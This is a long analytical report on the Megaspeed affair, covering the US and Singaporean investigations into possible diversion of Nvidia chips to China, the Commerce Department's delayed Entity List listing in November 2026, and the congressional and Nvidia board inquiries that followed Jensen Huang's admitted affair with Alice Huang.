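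The public evidence about Megaspeed consists mainly of customs records, contracts and an apparent shortage of tens of thousands of chips. This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not identify any server that Megaspeed sent to China, anyone who ordered such a shipment or any false document that went with one. Most of the people who could explain the shortage are probably outside the United States.

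Prosecutors may have much more than this. Few outsiders could have known about the undercover agent in New Jersey before the court papers became public. Someone also gave Reuters internal Megaspeed records. A person with that access could be a valuable witness, though the entries Reuters described mostly concern purchases and Alibaba's payments for computing power.

The Supermicro case suggests that prosecutors could also pursue people on the seller's side, as the defendants there were. Prosecutors were able to arrest two of them even though the servers had gone through Southeast Asia. No public evidence shows that anyone at an American supplier knowingly helped Megaspeed evade the rules, but anyone who did would be much easier to bring to court than a director in China.

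### Seventeen defendants in six investigations

The departments did not name the six investigations behind their figure of seventeen defendants. If Gatekeeper and Supermicro are among them, they account for six people, or seven defendants if Hsu's company counts. The other four would then have ten or eleven defendants between them. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes another chip case, against the owner of a California technology company accused of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers, but it is unclear whether the departments counted it.

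The Supermicro charges show that the Justice Department will take on a scheme worth billions. But nobody can tell whether six is a high number of investigations without knowing how many others ended without charges. The figure could be right even if dozens of Commerce investigations had made no progress, as CBS's anonymous sources claimed. It also counts people charged, some of whom may be acquitted, and none of them has been publicly charged over Megaspeed.

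The departments' other figure, an eighteen-fold rise in Commerce's export penalties compared with the Biden administration, is harder to believe if it compares totals. Commerce's settlement with Seagate in April 2023, under Biden, was for $300 million, and eighteen times that alone is $5.4 billion. The civil penalty against Cadence in 2025, one of the better-known recent cases, was about $95 million. Unless Commerce has imposed billions of dollars in other penalties, the departments must have compared something narrower, such as one year with another. The figure also covers every kind of export, so it doesn't measure progress on Megaspeed.

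### Singapore's investigation

Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, four months before the American check. The suspected crime was making false declarations about servers that companies had bought and sent through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published the government's account on 12 November 2026 in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*.

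Lying about where an Nvidia chip is going can be an offence in Singapore, but sending it to China is not in itself one, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, explained this in March 2025, after police had charged three men in the wider server investigation. He said that if companies had misstated the servers' destination in customs documents, they had defrauded Singapore's own agencies. He added that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had already asked the United States and Malaysia for information, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Singaporean and American investigators are therefore looking at different crimes, but both need to find out where the servers ended up.

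The US departments said the June 2025 check was carried out "in conjunction with" Singaporean officers, while Singapore's ministry called it a voluntary check by BIS, held on 24 June with Alice Huang present. "Voluntary" suggests that Megaspeed agreed to the check, and so may have had some say in what the agents saw. Singapore's police interviewed Huang the same day for their own case and impounded her passport to stop her from leaving.

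The ministry also said Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed from this check. That conflicts with The New York Times's report that US officials told Singapore about their concerns after visiting a Malaysian data centre in September 2024. Unless the officials spoke to a different agency or raised a general worry without naming the company, one of the accounts is wrong. The discrepancy matters for Nvidia too, because the newspaper's unnamed sources also said US officials had warned Nvidia at that time.

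The loss of Alice Huang's passport also helps to explain what Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was asking about that August. Press reports say Singapore had detained her, but the ministry's statement mentions only that police interviewed her and kept her passport. She could not leave Singapore for eight months. The ministry says BIS had not asked for the investigation, although police took her passport on the same day as the BIS check.

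In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence connected with the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, which is an alternative to prosecution and not a conviction, and barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day.

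This may be the most useful thing Singapore has found for American prosecutors. The ministry described her as chief executive, chair and "one of the key controllers" of Megaspeed, but the company's records listed her as managing director only until November 2023. If she lied about her role, prosecutors could argue that she knew it would cause trouble. But people lie to the police for many reasons, including embarrassment, and her role does not show where any chips went. Her living in Hong Kong also does not make Megaspeed a Chinese company.

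The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. In other server cases, Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Singapore had charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers, in a case with no apparent link to Megaspeed.

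### Singapore's complaint about Washington

The ministry said that Singapore had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States. Its complaint was about Supermicro, which had supplied servers relevant to the police investigation and had not cooperated fully. At a meeting on 7 July 2025, Singaporean officials first asked the US authorities to help secure the company's cooperation. Since September 2025 they have repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI.

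In its statement, the ministry described a lack of evidence and limited information from the United States and other jurisdictions, but did not say that one caused the other. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, reported that the authorities cited the limited information when explaining the lack of evidence. A reader of that report could easily conclude that Huang went free because Washington did not share enough. Most of Megaspeed's known shipments came from Aivres, so records from Supermicro might have helped more with the other companies under investigation.

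US agencies gave almost no public answer to the complaint. The State Department said it had nothing to add, the FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department pointed to its announcement of the Supermicro charges (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

The Justice Department's answer may explain more than it seems to, because the FBI was probably investigating people connected with Supermicro for at least part of the time that Singapore was asking for help with the company. Grand jury secrecy would have limited what prosecutors could share, and they would not have wanted a foreign request to alert their suspects. These are decent reasons for saying little before the arrests in March 2026 but weaker ones for the eight months afterwards, though prosecutors preparing for a trial may still have been reluctant to hand over evidence.

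The two governments have since tried to ease tensions. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, discussed Megaspeed with Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau in Washington in mid-November. Afterwards she said they had agreed to keep communicating, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was blunter on 24 November, hours after the United States moved to blacklist Megaspeed. Asked in Canberra whether Washington had done enough to help, he said, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026) also reports him saying that the two countries were working on a way for America to "do its own enforcement". They were still discussing who the end users of Megaspeed's chips were,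 which Singapore evidently did not know after investigating for 21 months.

### Whether the American case has stalled

The absence of public charges is poor evidence that prosecutors have done nothing. Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025, but the Justice Department did not announce the plea until December. Someone connected with Megaspeed could also have made a deal or be facing sealed charges.

Alice Huang's departure from Singapore is better evidence of how far the case had got by early 2026. She spent eight months there while police held her passport, and Singapore has an extradition treaty with the United States. The Justice Department led the case for the last few of those months. If prosecutors had been ready to charge her, even under seal, that was the time to ask Singapore to arrest her. They may have expected Singapore to refuse or been interested only in the company, but the simplest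 explanation is that they did not yet have a case against her.

The case showed little sign of progress in the months that followed. The subpoena to Nvidia became public about a year after the transfer, and Singapore was still asking basic questions about end users in late November. If prosecutors had secretly been close to trial, they would probably have answered some of those questions, although they might not have shared the answers with Singapore.

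The investigation most likely remained open but moved slowly because prosecutors could not show where the chips had gone. Low priority may also have slowed it, but a committed team would have faced the same problem. Gatekeeper moved much faster, but its investigators had seized chips and suspects in the United States.

Malaysia may now be the best place to look for the missing evidence. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Malaysian authorities have begun investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware it had imported. They can inspect the data centres and warehouses, and compare Megaspeed's imports with what later left the country. The main accusation against Megaspeed will be much weaker if the chips are still there, but if they are gone, the export records may identify the shipments American prosecutors need.

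## Why Megaspeed was not blacklisted until November 2026

The US government could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, cutting off its supply of American chips, without charging it with a crime or finding out where its earlier chips went. The Commerce Department listed it on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the department's agents visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang. Ten days before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that several departments had wanted it for months, and he pointed to Commerce as the reason it had not happened.

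### How a company gets on the list

The standard of evidence for blacklisting a company is low. According to an October notice by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), or BIS, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. American courts use the phrase "specific and articulable facts" to describe the grounds for suspicion a police officer needs to stop someone in the street. The government can therefore list a company for what it might do, without proof that it has done anything wrong.

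The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to blacklist. Commerce chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy departments are also members, and Treasury joins "where appropriate", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under the export regulations, any member department can propose a company, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal unless every member agrees to postpone. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A department that loses a vote can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board, both chaired by Commerce officials, and finally to the president.

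The company has no say beforehand, because BIS can publish a listing without notice or public comment. Afterwards, the company can ask the committee to remove the listing, but a court challenge is unlikely to succeed because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the usual judicial review of agency actions.

A criminal case is much harder to make than a listing, because prosecutors have to prove that someone wilfully committed a particular crime. A listing doesn't establish guilt or send anyone to prison, but it takes effect at once and could be worse than a conviction for a company whose whole business is running Nvidia chips.

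Nvidia's "no sell" decision was far weaker than a listing because it restricted only Nvidia. A listing that named Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, would have required a licence for the Nvidia chips that arrived in November 2025, whoever sold them.

In late September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company that listed parties own by 50 per cent or more (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities*, 2025). It suspended the rule that November and, a year later, extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). While the rule is suspended, a listing covers a subsidiary only if BIS names it, so it would have mattered whether BIS named the subsidiary.

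### The listing of 23 November

BIS named seven companies in its notice, Federal Register document 2026-23999. It filed the notice on 23 November, and it took effect the same day, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists three companies in Singapore (Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions), three in Malaysia (Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International), and Megaspeed (Thailand). It places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, although "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian company. BIS also listed "7Road International" as an alias of the Singapore and Thai Megaspeed companies. The name comes from the Chinese gaming group from which Megaspeed was split off.

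Apex is the Alibaba subsidiary that paid Megaspeed for computing power, not a Megaspeed affiliate, so the government blacklisted a large customer along with the supplier. BIS did not mention Alibaba in the notice, though Telecompaper headlined its report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Alibaba said it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation.

BIS listed the seven companies, citing a "significant risk" that they were diverting advanced computing goods or would start to. It did not claim that any of them had diverted anything, and it did not identify any chips or sites, so the listing doesn't show where Megaspeed's missing chips are. Megaspeed had previously denied wrongdoing and said it complied with US and local laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

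Anyone who wants to send these companies an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bonifacic (2026) pointed out in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* that this applies to Nvidia. It also applies to a Taiwanese or Malaysian distributor selling Nvidia's products, and it covers ordinary network equipment as well as AI chips.

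But the listing changed less than it would have a year earlier. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The rule took effect on publication, so Megaspeed already needed a licence for new Nvidia chips when BIS listed it four days later. The listing extended the licence requirement to everything else Megaspeed might buy from America, and signalled to sellers that licences would almost certainly be refused. In autumn 2025 a genuinely Singaporean buyer could still get Nvidia's best chips without a licence, so a listing then would have ended that access.

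Megaspeed can keep and run the servers it has after the listing, because owning and running a machine is not an export. But the company will have trouble maintaining them, because replacement processors, spare parts and software updates that are not publicly available now need a licence. Processors in large clusters fail regularly, so Megaspeed's capacity should shrink over time. Alibaba can probably keep using the servers remotely for as long as they work.

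A separate rule could affect the installed servers more than the listing. US export law forbids people to use, service or move goods that they know were exported unlawfully. If investigators established that Megaspeed was Chinese-controlled when it bought its servers, running them could be a violation. This rule already applied before the listing.

### Who wanted the listing, and since when

On 13 November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). ("War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, and USTR is the Office of the US Trade Representative.) Asked about the delay, he referred people to Commerce's "internal processes". He also said that his deputy had been pushing for the listing for months, the Associated Press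 reported (Catalini and Rugaber, *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*).

Bessent did not say when those months began. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his top advisers to act against Megaspeed since autumn 2025. The two accounts may describe different stages of one campaign, since officials could press for action without proposing a listing.

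Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, heard repeated warnings about Megaspeed at meetings of the departments' deputies, the same sources said. He answered that it was "a decision for the secretary". *Trump Officials Clashed Over Firm at Heart of Nvidia Affair* (Swanson and Mickle, 2026) also reported that he deferred to Lutnick. This makes Lutnick central to the delay, but it doesn't clear Kessler, whose bureau could have prepared a proposal for Lutnick to approve or refuse.

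In May 2026 Lutnick received an intelligence memo overseen by Marco Rubio, who is both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser. One of Curi and Caputo's sources said that Lutnick had resisted action ever since he received a memo by Rubio about the problems with Megaspeed. If that is right, Lutnick knew about the problems for the last six months before the company was blacklisted.

Bessent reportedly confronted Lutnick at the White House on 5 November, the Thursday after the midterm elections. In both accounts, Bessent demanded to know why Megaspeed was not on the list, but the accounts differ on Lutnick's answer. Curi and Caputo's sources said that he stammered and promised to look into it, while the people who spoke to Swanson and Mickle said he replied that Commerce could now move quickly. The first answer suggests that Lutnick was not ready to act, and the second suggests that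 he was. He may have said both things, or the people briefed on the exchange may have passed on the version that suited them.

Commerce's spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, called the story false and said the two secretaries "had no such conversation." She firmly denied the conversation but not the delay. In a television interview two days later, Bessent neither repeated the story nor denied that there was tension between him and Lutnick. If the reports are right, the date counts in Bessent's favour, because 5 November was three days before Jensen Huang's admission of the affair became public. He was therefore not just joining in after the scandal broke, although senior officials may have known that the story was coming.

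Bessent is a poor judge of Lutnick, though, because the two competed to be Treasury Secretary after the 2024 election and clashed over trade policy after Bessent won. He had strong reason to blame Commerce for Megaspeed. President Trump gave his account some support by saying that Lutnick "might have delayed it", but it is unclear whether Trump knew of a delay or was only allowing for one.

Senators from both parties also criticised Commerce. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, challenged the department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, criticised the department too. The complaint was therefore not confined to Bessent's side of a cabinet feud, but neither senator took part in the departments' discussions of the listing.

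### What "the pen" means

*Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarizes Bessent as saying that only Commerce had the power to restrict Megaspeed. The committee's rules do not support that claim.

State and Defense each have a vote, and either could have proposed blacklisting Megaspeed. With Treasury taking part, the three would have had a majority of the five members. Without Treasury, State and Defense would have had two votes out of four and needed Energy, whose position Bessent did not mention. The Trade Representative is not on the committee. If the proposal had failed, its supporters could have appealed, and Rubio, Bessent and the Defense Secretary all had ready access to the president.

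Commerce can delay a listing. It circulates proposals, chairs the meetings, publishes the final rule and holds most of the evidence about export violations. The 30-day clock doesn't start until the chair circulates a proposal. But if the chair never circulated one, other departments that badly wanted the listing could have complained to the White House about that too.

No public account mentions a formal proposal or a vote before November 2026. Either Commerce blocked a proposal, or the other departments asked for one and did not insist when Commerce stalled. The committee's records would show which happened. Based on what is public so far, Commerce bears most of the blame for the delay, but Bessent's phrase understates the responsibility of his own department and its allies.

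### The possible reasons for waiting

Commerce has not given a public reason that would settle the matter. Its joint statement with the Department of Justice on 17 November, four days after Bessent's interview, was an obvious place to give one, but it did not mention the Entity List. The dates are therefore the main evidence for testing the possible reasons.

One possible reason for the delay was to avoid warning suspects, since listing a company reveals the government's interest in it. This was a good reason to wait before June 2025, but a weak one afterwards, because agents had by then visited Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive. The New York Times made the government's interest public on 9 October 2025. Investigators might still have wanted to hide their interest in a less obvious company, such as Swiftdata, but they could have listed Megaspeed and left the others for later.

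The Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its inquiry late in 2025, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) also reported. Prosecutors could have asked Commerce to delay blacklisting Megaspeed for the same reason, to protect the criminal case. For example, they might have wanted to watch where new shipments went or keep a cooperative witness inside the company.

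A request from the Justice Department to wait is the most respectable explanation, and it fits the start of the delay well but not the end. The criminal investigation was still open on 23 November 2026, with no public charges, and Commerce listed Megaspeed anyway. If prosecutors had objected for a year, something made them stop within about two weeks of the scandal. Lutnick could also have ended the argument with Bessent by saying that Justice had asked Commerce to wait, but he doesn't say this in either version of their conversation.

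A lack of evidence doesn't seem to explain the delay. In October 2025, officials had no conclusive proof that Megaspeed had sent chips to China, but a listing doesn't require conclusive proof. They knew by then that Megaspeed was a formerly Chinese company with obscure ownership and mostly Chinese customers, that it had bought billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and that their own agents suspected it of diversion. That seems enough to establish a "significant risk". Bloomberg's December report of the missing chips strengthened the case.

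Commerce may have learned something new in 2026, perhaps from the intelligence in Rubio's memo. But the only reason it gave for the blacklisting was risk, and it could have given that reason a year earlier.

**Trade diplomacy.** Curi and Caputo's sources said that Lutnick spent a year "undoing" other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war with China. The dates support this explanation better than the others. On 30 October 2025 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce under which Washington suspended the rule that extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' affiliates. By 11 November 2026 Commerce had added no companies to the list in more than a year, according to Curi and Caputo's review of the Federal Register. BIS had published a batch of listings in early October 2025, so the additions stopped at about the time of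 the truce.

Curi and Caputo also pointed to a Reuters report that the government was holding off on listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms that officials considered security risks. By that account, Megaspeed was one of many companies affected by a general freeze on listings. China had reason to care about Megaspeed despite its Singapore address, since a thorough listing would also affect Alibaba.

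One difficulty with this explanation is that Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, led the trade talks with China, and by Bessent's account both of their offices wanted Megaspeed listed. If they did not think a listing would wreck the truce, Lutnick was being more careful with it than the negotiators were. But they may have been content with the freeze at first and changed their minds during 2026, which the phrase "for months" would allow.

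The other difficulty with the truce explanation is that the truce had not obviously ended when Commerce acted. BIS renewed the suspension of the affiliates rule on 9 November 2026 and listed Megaspeed two weeks later. The truce explains well why the government waited, but a change in the politics better explains its decision to act. The broader chip rule of 19 November suggests that policy towards Chinese access was hardening generally, though that rule also came after the politics had changed.

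The delay may have been a favour to Nvidia. Lutnick was reportedly close to Jensen Huang, and Catalini and Rugaber noted a Times report that he had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China. The delay let Nvidia keep earning money when server makers sold its chips to Megaspeed, and spared it the embarrassment of having one of its official cloud partners on a government blacklist.

Nvidia's direct gain was modest for a company of its size, and smaller still if it had already stopped its own sales. A freeze on more than 100 firms would also be a strange way to help one supplier with one customer. No published evidence shows that Nvidia asked Commerce not to list Megaspeed. A person familiar with the BIS investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened in it. That is hard to reconcile with Tim Teter's emails unless "intervened" means more than making contact, and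 the statement does not cover the listing.

Commerce posted the listing hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang. The timing is at least as likely to be a coincidence as a sign that officials had waited until he was safe, because they had been under heavy public pressure for two weeks and the listing had to go through the interagency committee first.

Trade and Nvidia's interests are hard to separate completely, because an official who wanted calm relations with Beijing and one who wanted Nvidia to sell more chips there would both have left Megaspeed off the list. Lutnick may have wanted both. The best evidence of which consideration counted would be the emails or notes in which he or Kessler explained the decision to colleagues. Curi and Caputo's sources, who were on the other side of the argument, mentioned only the trade war.

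## The inquiries into Nvidia's and the Commerce Department's conduct

By early December 2026, several groups of lawmakers had asked the Commerce Department for the emails and notes that would explain how it handled Megaspeed. The department's inspector general had announced a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips, and Nvidia's directors were running their own investigation. None of these inquiries had published findings. Reports of an affair between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang prompted most of them, so much of their work concerns spying and personal judgement. Only some of the investigators have asked about Nvidia's contact with the agents on the Megaspeed case.

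### The relationship

On 8 November 2026, Jensen Huang told Nvidia's employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife and took "full responsibility", according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Nvidia's probe into CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He did not name Alice Huang (Scribner, *The mysterious woman at the center of Nvidia's Chinese spy scandal*, 2026), but the New York Times had reported their relationship ten days earlier. Photographs show the two together in 2024 and 2025.

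He admitted an affair, but the claim that she worked for China comes from US officials, most of them unnamed. The Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, recruited her to seek information about Jensen Huang and to influence how he felt about selling AI chips to Chinese firms. Such influence would be very hard to detect, because he had publicly called the export controls a failure and selling to China was plainly in Nvidia's interest, so he would probably have argued for it even if he had never met her.

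Nobody has proved the espionage claim in court or published the intelligence behind it, and Reuters could not verify the Times's account. Scribner said it was unclear what the woman accused of spying had told Beijing, or whether any of it came from Jensen Huang. China denies that she is a spy. She did not respond to the Times, and Reuters could not find her for comment. Megaspeed has said that it obeys export controls, but this does not address the spying allegation.

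Her position at Megaspeed matters more to the case than whether she was a spy. Documents compiled by Tesari AI, a national security startup, show that her company Huang Le Limited became Megaspeed's sole owner in March 2023, Scribner reported. A company called Swiftdata bought Megaspeed that November, and she soon resigned as a director, but employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept running the business. Nvidia's chief executive was therefore involved with the person who apparently ran one of its biggest customers in Southeast Asia, which is a conflict of interest.

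### Whether the affair explains Nvidia's approach

The Times found no clear reason why Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, approached the agents in August 2025. Teter's sworn testimony has since connected the approach to Alice Huang, but it does not establish whether Jensen Huang wanted the information for her sake or for Nvidia's.

Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter also testified that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job at Nvidia. CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says* also reported this, and Paoletto said the job was in government relations. If Meeks described the testimony correctly, Alice Huang was willing to use her access to Jensen Huang to ask for favours, and a request for help with the Singapore police would be consistent with that. But her request for a job does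 not show that he was willing to change Nvidia's conduct to help her.

Companies usually handle a conflict like this by keeping the executive out of decisions about the customer. Nvidia could not do that, because Jensen Huang had not told it about the conflict. He testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he "did not volunteer my affairs to the board of directors or the company", and that the board had not asked him directly until recently (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). So he took part in the meeting with Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and Teter then acted on its outcome.

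This was a serious failure on Huang's part. The conflict of interest gave him a private reason to help Megaspeed, but to prove interference, an investigator would still have to show that he acted on it and that the agents' work changed as a result.

Nvidia's dealings with other customers would be a useful comparison. If Teter routinely called Commerce when a big customer got into trouble with the police, the affair explains little, but it becomes a much likelier explanation if Megaspeed was the only customer treated this way. For now, the affair probably helps explain why Nvidia's most senior people were discussing a police matter with Alice Huang at all. It explains less about why Teter put the question to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

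### Who knew what, and when

No published account suggests that Kessler or his agents knew about the affair in August 2025. Unnamed sources say President Trump received a briefing about it in October 2025, the earliest date reported for any senior official's knowledge of it. If those dates are right, the officials who dealt with Teter's emails saw an awkward request from a powerful company, without the context that makes the emails look much worse now.

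Before Trump's trip to China in May 2026, senior officials received a classified memo, overseen by Marco Rubio, which warned that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was close to a Chinese spy, according to Public Trust Tracker's chronology. The Times reported that Rubio learned during a refuelling stop in Alaska that Huang was joining the trip, and told Trump about the intelligence. CNN reported the same account, citing one source. Trump contradicted it on 9 November when, asked whether he had known at the time, he replied, "No, I didn't hear about it then."

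At Nvidia, Jensen Huang knew about the affair and knew at least that Singapore was investigating Alice Huang. Teter, the company's chief lawyer, knew about the American inquiry too. Representative Brian Mast believes Teter did not know about the affair. If that is right, Teter was handling the Megaspeed problem without knowing the most important fact about it.

Intelligence officials could have warned Nvidia through a "defensive briefing", which is given to people whom a foreign intelligence service is targeting. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons have asked for any records about whether to give the company one, but their letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) does not say whether a briefing took place. If officials warned Nvidia's directors in 2025, the board's decision to open an inquiry only after the press reports would be hard to defend. If they did not, they went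 about a year without telling the board that they considered the man running the country's most important chip company a target.

### Nvidia's board inquiry

Nvidia announced its inquiry when Huang made his admission. A committee made up only of independent directors, who are not company executives, runs it with help from outside lawyers. Nvidia said the inquiry was about the reporting that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. The company did not say that it covered Teter's contact with Commerce.

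A thorough inquiry into whether Alice Huang exploited her access to Nvidia's chief executive would also have to examine what the company did for her. The best-documented example is its attempt to learn about the Singapore case. But the directors decide how far the lawyers go, and they could limit the inquiry to whether she obtained trade secrets. The outside lawyers matter because a general counsel would often oversee an internal investigation, and Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, is a witness in this one.

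The board has also created a National Security and Export Control Committee of independent directors and is looking for a chief compliance officer. Both steps are mainly for the future, and Nvidia did not say that either the committee or the officer would examine the events of August 2025. Trump seems to have wanted something broader. According to Orton, he said when he welcomed Huang's return that Nvidia should continue its "thorough internal investigation" of whether it had complied with export controls.

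Huang was out of his job for eleven days. Days before the board reversed itself, its chair, Harvey Jones, told analysts that it did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply, and Elon Musk and others in the industry were lobbying for him. When the board reinstated him on 23 November, the shares rose 29 per cent before trading opened. Trump said he had "convinced" the directors. Huang later testified that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board.

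The directors said they made the decision because they were satisfied with Huang's candour after a series of meetings, and because "input from senior levels" of the government had made them confident that he posed no national security risk. Neither reason addresses whether he used the company to help Alice Huang. The government's assurance is also weaker than it sounds, because it came from an administration whose own handling of Megaspeed is under examination.

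The board reinstated Huang while its investigation was still going on. The directors who voted for him therefore have a motive to read the evidence generously, since any serious finding against him would embarrass them. As the inquiry began, Nvidia said the board had "no reason to believe" the affair had compromised national security or company secrets, but there still seems to be a good deal to check. When House members asked about Huang taking his personal devices to China, Teter said, "I don't know what Jensen was thinking", according to an excerpt published by the Select Committee on the CCP.

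Nvidia says the committee will finish its work and that Huang is cooperating. The company had published no findings by 7 December, and in the reinstatement announcement it did not commit to publishing any. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has also opened a civil inquiry into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, Nolan reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

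### What Congress has asked

Members of both parties have written to Nvidia and the government. These are the main requests that touch on the Megaspeed case.

| Date (2026) | Who asked | What they asked for, and by when | Public answer by 7 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | Republican chairs Moolenaar, Mast and Crawford | A reply from Jensen Huang by 11 November and a closed briefing on 18 November | Huang gave a long interview on 1 December |
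| 11 November | Democrats Warren and Coons | Confirmation by 17 November that Commerce, the State Department and the White House were preserving records | None known |
| 12 November | Democrats Wyden and Neal | Preservation of Commerce's records on chip tariffs, export licences and contacts with Nvidia | None known |
| About 13 November | Republican chair Scott | Testimony from Jensen Huang on 3 December, and from Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Huang testified; Lutnick's interview is due on 17 December |
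| 18 November | Republican chair Guthrie | Briefings from Nvidia, Lutnick and Kessler | None known |
| 19 November | Democrats Meeks and Kamlager-Dove | Answers and documents by 1 December on Nvidia's influence over the Megaspeed case | General statements to the press |

John Moolenaar, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, who chair the House's China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees, wrote five days before the Times revealed Teter's emails. They asked how far the relationship had put national security at risk, but probably could not have asked about the contact because it was not yet public. Their inquiry has since widened. When Moolenaar and Mast released the transcript of Teter's interview on 7 December, they said there were real questions about whether Jensen Huang had Nvidia take "improper actions on behalf of Megaspeed and Alice Huang", according to the Select Committee on the CCP.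 They did not claim to have an answer and called for more investigation.

Huang's interview with four lawmakers lasted nearly 12 hours, and Teter's the next day lasted nine. Paoletto reported that Mast said Huang often replied that he did not know or could not recall, and accused him of "willful blindness". Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge in law, so the phrase would be serious in a legal filing, but Mast was talking to reporters. He also said that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang. Readers can check this claim because the committees have released both transcripts, including 183 pages of Teter's answers, as noted in CBS News' *House lawmakers release transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter interview*.

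Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had warned Huang that the committee would subpoena him if he did not come voluntarily (Milwaukee Sun, *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony*). The committee wanted answers to questions raising "grave national security concerns" (Pringle, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*). At the hearing, Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. But he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting or would divert" them there. A supplier's stated belief does not settle whether it broke the rules. Huang also said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from recent press reports.

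Lutnick is due to give the committee a sworn, transcribed interview on 17 December and has said he looks forward to "clearing the air" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). The committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear. Senators could ask him who told the agents to clear contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and whether he knew about Teter's approach at the time. Kessler could answer both questions better. Brett Guthrie requested a briefing from him and other officials (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*), but briefings are usually not given under oath.

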